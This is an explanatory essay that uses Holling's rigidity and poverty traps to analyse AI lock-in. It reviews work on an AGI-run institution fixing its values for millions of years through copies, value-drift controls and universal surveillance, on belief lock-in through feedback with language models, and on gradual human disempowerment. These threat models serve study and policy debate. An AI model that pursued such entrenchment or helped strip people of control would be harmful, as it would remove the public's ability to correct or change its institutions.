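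Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance*, cite Holling's 1973 article for the concept of resilience but do not draw on the later account of traps. They argue that governments adapt slowly because information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, while markets reward companies for keeping information to themselves. They favour spreading decisions across many overlapping institutions. Fath and colleagues made a similar point about information in nested systems.

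Perhaps these researchers pass over the traps because they worry mainly about sudden change. They need a theory that explains surprises, such as cascading failures and unexpected new abilities, whereas the traps explain why a bad situation persists.

Two models from 2026 come closer to the mechanism behind the traps. Battu (2026), in *Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization*, models how AI's predictions affect people's and institutions' capacity to explore when several arrangements can sustain themselves. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) compares different amounts of governance in a simulation. On an index of how well humans and AI coexist, moderate governance scored 0.991, no governance 0.320 and excessive governance 0.352. Without governance, conflict was high and one side came to dominate. Excessive governance prevented domination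 but suppressed useful development, and recovery took almost three times as long as under moderate governance.

The result resembles Carpenter and Brock's finding that adaptive capacity is highest at an intermediate amount of control. The case with excessive governance looks something like a rigidity trap, although its slow recovery does not suggest the high resilience expected of one. The case without governance is a poor match for a poverty trap because its problem is domination rather than depletion. The numbers depend on how the modellers defined coexistence and what they assumed about governance, so they cannot show how much regulation real AI needs.

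## Would AI lock-in be a rigidity trap, a poverty trap or neither?

The answer depends on what gets locked in. An institution that used advanced AI to fix its values permanently would closely match Holling's rigidity trap. A gradual loss of human control is harder to classify, because society could grow richer while most people lost the means to change it. The AI industry so far fits neither trap. The researchers who describe these outcomes do not score them on potential, connectedness and resilience, or compare them to Holling's traps.

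### Could AI keep an institution stable forever?

The idea that AI could make a society stable for billions of years circulated for some time without much supporting argument. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, called his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman then argued in detail in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extreme stability feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They say little about how likely anyone is to pursue such stability.

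Such an institution would first have to preserve its values. Computers can copy data exactly, and if the institution stores many copies and uses the version that most of them share, the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. It could even store its values as a whole AI mind that had discussed hard cases with the founders at length. Centuries later, someone could start a fresh copy and ask what the founders would have wanted.

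The institution would also need staff who act on its values. AGI systems might not have aims of their own, as human officials do, but they would have to keep learning about a changing world, and this could shift their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and briefing several fresh copies in different ways before an important decision. A very cautious institution could also forbid philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress.

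Finally, it would have to fend off rivals. An institution that already had uncontested military and economic power could assign an AI to watch every person. Renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and computing prices have fallen for decades. The three conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

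This institution would score high on all three of Holling's properties, with enormous wealth, tight control and a great capacity to absorb shocks. But a trap must also be harmful, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that some lasting arrangements would be welcome, such as permanent protection of basic rights. An institution could also be stable against everything except a democratic vote, and so keep the ability to change that a rigidity trap lacks. Their definition of lock-in covers any event that sharply narrows the range of likely futures, including human extinction, which would leave no human society to be trapped.

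### Would a rigid AI institution destroy itself?

Holling expected rigid systems to become more vulnerable the longer they lasted. Finnveden and colleagues reviewed the reasons past governments fell and argued that AI could remove most of them. The last column of the table lists the exceptions they acknowledge, along with some that resilience theory suggests.

| Cause of decay | How AI could remove it | What might remain |
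|---|---|---|
| Invasion, or a better example abroad | A world government has no foreign rivals | Alien civilizations |
| Death of leaders | AI systems do not age, and copies can replace them | Gradual drift in values |
| Coups | AI systems replace soldiers and officials | Hacking, or a fault that all copies share |
| New technology that favours new values | The institution controls or halts research | Dangers that only new technology could avert |
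| Natural disasters | Copies and supplies exist all over the world | The death of the Sun, if no one has left Earth |

Some of these causes may matter less than they seem. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. The economist Bryan Caplan, however, considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

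Shared faults are a more serious problem. Keeping many copies protects against independent errors, but if a thousand copies have the same flaw, a majority vote returns the same wrong answer. The three authors say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much surveillance the institution would need, because a hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralized.

Tight control can also let a problem build up unseen, as fire suppression lets dead wood accumulate. An institution that shields its AI systems from unfamiliar ideas never finds out whether the systems could cope with those ideas. However, the institution only has to be rigid about its goals. It could keep correcting mistakes and improving its methods, which Soviet leaders found difficult because economic reform threatened the party's control.

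Whether Holling's prediction holds therefore depends largely on whether an AI can keep learning about the world without changing its values. If it can, the institution could be a rigidity trap that does not undermine itself. Otherwise, the institution must either let its values drift or stop learning, and if it stops learning, it will eventually meet something it cannot handle. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably prevent drift, but they are less certain of this than of the rest of their argument.

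Even a collapse might lead to little renewal. Holling observed that renewal after a deep collapse usually happens somewhere else, and a world government would leave no place outside its control.

### Can beliefs lock in without anyone planning it?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) investigates a scenario in which lock-in could happen without a dictator. Language models learn people's beliefs from data and repeat them to users, whose later messages become new training data. Users treat the model as an independent source, although its answers partly reflect what they and others already told it. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become too confident.

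The mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and listens to the AI, which combines everyone's estimates. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Each time confidence passes from the AI to the people and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while evidence from measurements accumulates only steadily, and the group settles on a false answer. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth.

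With 100 people, both weights need only exceed 0.1 for the group to get stuck. A large group won't necessarily get stuck, though, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. In these equations, the lock-in is permanent only if people's trust in the AI stays high. If they discounted the AI enough to bring the product below 1, the old belief would fade as new measurements arrived, and the group would move back toward the truth.

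Qiu and colleagues next simulated the process in text, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The model played both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that summarized those opinions and reported back. On all four topics, which included population decline and US campaign finance, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the result shows little about how stubborn real people would be.

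The researchers also analysed about 840,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year, measuring how varied the users' moral, political and religious concepts were. Variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers do not know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

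A population stuck in this way would resemble a rigidity trap in its connectedness, because everyone's beliefs pass through one hub and unusual ideas disappear. But nobody would be suppressing those ideas, and the model does not include wealth. Such a population fits the SARAS Institute's definition, which is based only on connectedness, better than Holling's.

### What if people lose the capacity to respond?

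Other accounts of lock-in are about weakness. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. People influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because institutions need their labour and cooperation. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Losses in one area then cause losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn affect the economy. The loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

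*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a more general pattern in which a threat damages the capacity to respond to it. For example, HIV attacks the immune system that should fight it, and a criminal gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, which makes the next crime easier. A society can lose the ability to understand a problem, to act on it, or to coordinate. Beyond a critical threshold, it can no longer recover without outside help, though it may still have considerable power.

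This is the closest match to Holling's poverty trap. A society that cannot act has low potential, one that cannot coordinate has low connectedness, and one that every new threat weakens further has low resilience. *Disempowerment spirals* mentions the poverty trap as an example of a pattern that is easier to understand as a whole than as the result of a single threat, but it does not develop the comparison or mention Holling. It also admits to having no tight argument for its view that most existential risks would involve such a spiral.

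*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a sudden AI catastrophe from one that accumulates. In the accumulative version, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and mass surveillance gradually weaken institutions, markets and social trust. A modest shock then sets off failures that spread from one system to another, and civilization never recovers. In Holling's terms, the society before the shock would be in the late conservation phase, wealthy and tightly connected but losing resilience. It would enter a poverty trap only after the collapse, so a government watching for poverty would notice the danger too late.

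### Can a rich society be in a poverty trap?

Gradual disempowerment could happen without a collapse and without making society poor. AI could run farms, factories and laboratories better than people do, and total wealth could increase greatly. Such a society as a whole would not be in a poverty trap by Holling's definition, though its human members might be if they could not use any of that wealth to change things.

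Bellanca (2026), in *When Frontiers Do Not Convert*, offers a formal account of how a society could become more technologically advanced and less capable at once. What matters is how openly people can use a technology and correct its mistakes. Let Φ be an advance in technology and Ω the share of its use that is open and correctable. Open use brings a benefit of λ, and closed use does damage of ψ. The change in society's capability is

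ΔG = Φ[Ωλ − (1 − Ω)ψ].

Capability rises only if Ω, the share of use that is open, is greater than ψ/(λ + ψ). If open use brings a benefit (λ) of 1 and closed use does damage (ψ) of 0.5, the threshold is one third. If only a quarter of use is open, each unit of new technology reduces capability by 0.125, so doubling the size of a technological advance doubles the loss.

In this model, surveillance cannot replace the ability to correct a system. A company may know exactly how its AI fails a hospital, but that does not help if the hospital has no right to change the AI. Closed systems can also show hysteresis, meaning that they are harder to reopen than they were to close. Some reopen easily when pressure eases, while others stay closed because users have lost skills or built everything around one supplier. Bellanca proposes ways to measure these quantities but does not estimate them, so the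 model shows only that rich societies could lose capability.

People in such a society would fit the lock-in trap that Allison and Hobbs proposed for Western Australia, with low potential, high connectedness and high resilience, better than the poverty trap, because they would be tightly connected to the AI systems they depended on. The wheat farmers there likewise depended on their suppliers and could not afford to change course. The government of a highly automated country might resemble Holling's corrupt regimes in resource-rich countries. It could live on taxes from AI companies, as those regimes live on oil, and have little need for its citizens' consent. The same country could therefore have a rigid state and a population without the means to change it.

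### When is dependence on AI only temporary?

Losing a skill is not always a trap, since people may regain it after they stop relying on AI. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (Battu, 2026) models how AI help can narrow a person's search for solutions. If a student sees the AI's answer before trying any approaches, the student's later thinking tends to stay close to it. The same help has less effect if the student has already explored several approaches.

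In the model, two students each get help for a period L and work alone for another period L, but one gets help first and the other gets it second. Working alone builds up a range of approaches at rate ρ, while the narrowing caused by help fades at rate δ. At the end, the narrowing in the student who got help first is e^((ρ−δ)L) times that in the other student. Early help therefore does more lasting harm than later help only when ρ is greater than δ, so that people discover alternatives faster than the narrowing fades.

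If ρ is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and L is 5 weeks, the factor is e², or about 7.4, but the narrowing halves every 6.9 weeks after the help stops. After 20 weeks, the early-help student's narrowing has fallen to the level at which the other student finished. Battu calls this a fading memory and distinguishes it from hysteresis. The narrowing is not a trap, because nothing in the model sustains it.

AI help that narrows people's thinking could become a trap if the narrowing made them ask for more help, which narrowed their thinking further. Testing for this would require observing people for long enough after they lose access to AI to distinguish lock-in from slow recovery. Researchers could easily confuse the two in a short study because, in the model, a moderate difference in narrowing can produce a much larger difference in how long someone takes to abandon a poor approach. Battu proposes an experiment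 that gives people identical help early or late and then tests them without it. If the two groups performed alike, the proposed mechanism would be wrong for that kind of task.

### Is the AI industry in a trap now?

The industry's physical investments are the best evidence of rigidity. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how data centres and supply chains become costly to change once companies have built them. Habits of thought also make change harder, because when one approach dominates, universities teach it, standards are built around it and researchers neglect alternatives that need less computing power. An oil and gas expert they interviewed said that some data centre operators now want direct gas connections, which would give each industry a stake in the other. Their study rests on a literature review and six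 interviews, so it identifies possible mechanisms without showing how common they are.

The scale of investment adds to the inertia. Schön and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They also cite a McKinsey projection that worldwide data-centre demand will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030. Companies investing this much have a strong reason to keep AI dependent on huge amounts of computing power.

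But a rigidity trap also suppresses novelty, and there is little sign of that in the AI industry, where newcomers can still catch up. Several of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese companies. One of these companies, DeepSeek, built a model that matched others in its class with a fraction of the computing power, an example that Schön and colleagues themselves give.

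These facts are compatible, because models can change quickly while the infrastructure they run on does not. The downloadable models need chips and data centres too. The success of new developers is also not evidence of how easily a bank or hospital could switch suppliers.

Heavy investment does not prove resilience either. If revenue disappoints, data centre costs could bankrupt a company while a more flexible rival survives. Schön and colleagues also warn that building AI into power grids, water systems and food production could allow a local failure to spread. Both vulnerabilities are signs of a late conservation phase rather than a rigidity trap. The evidence for a rigidity trap would be stronger if the gap between open and closed models widened for years, new companies could not get chips, and the largest firms kept their position through a severe shock. An industry with this much money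 cannot be in a poverty trap, but people who come to depend on it could be.

### What would each diagnosis mean for policy?

People often wait for a crisis to change a rigid system, but an institution like the one Finnveden and colleagues describe might never face one. Governments would have to act before it formed, by preventing any state or company from gaining uncontested dominance and by keeping decisions open to later votes. But dispersing power also has risks, because some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later, as Finnveden and colleagues note.

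If the danger is a loss of capacity, governments need to build capacity. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt recommend finding and containing problems early, because the critical threshold comes well before the worst harm. They also favour strengthening society's general ability to respond, since one threat can leave society vulnerable to others. For people who are dependent in a rich society, Bellanca's model suggests rights to inspect, suspend and change the AI systems they use. Temporary dependence needs a much milder remedy, such as a teacher asking students to attempt a problem before they consult the AI.

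A wrong diagnosis could make matters worse. A government that thought society was too fragmented to cope might give a single agency control over all advanced AI, creating the dominance that permanent lock-in requires. One that saw only excessive control might break up the institutions people need to organize a response. Mistaking slow recovery for a trap can also lead to bad policy, but a school that needlessly bans AI can lift the ban the next year, whereas waiting for a recovery that never comes could be an irreversible mistake. This is a good reason to require less evidence for acting against extreme concentrations of power than for banning a useful tool.
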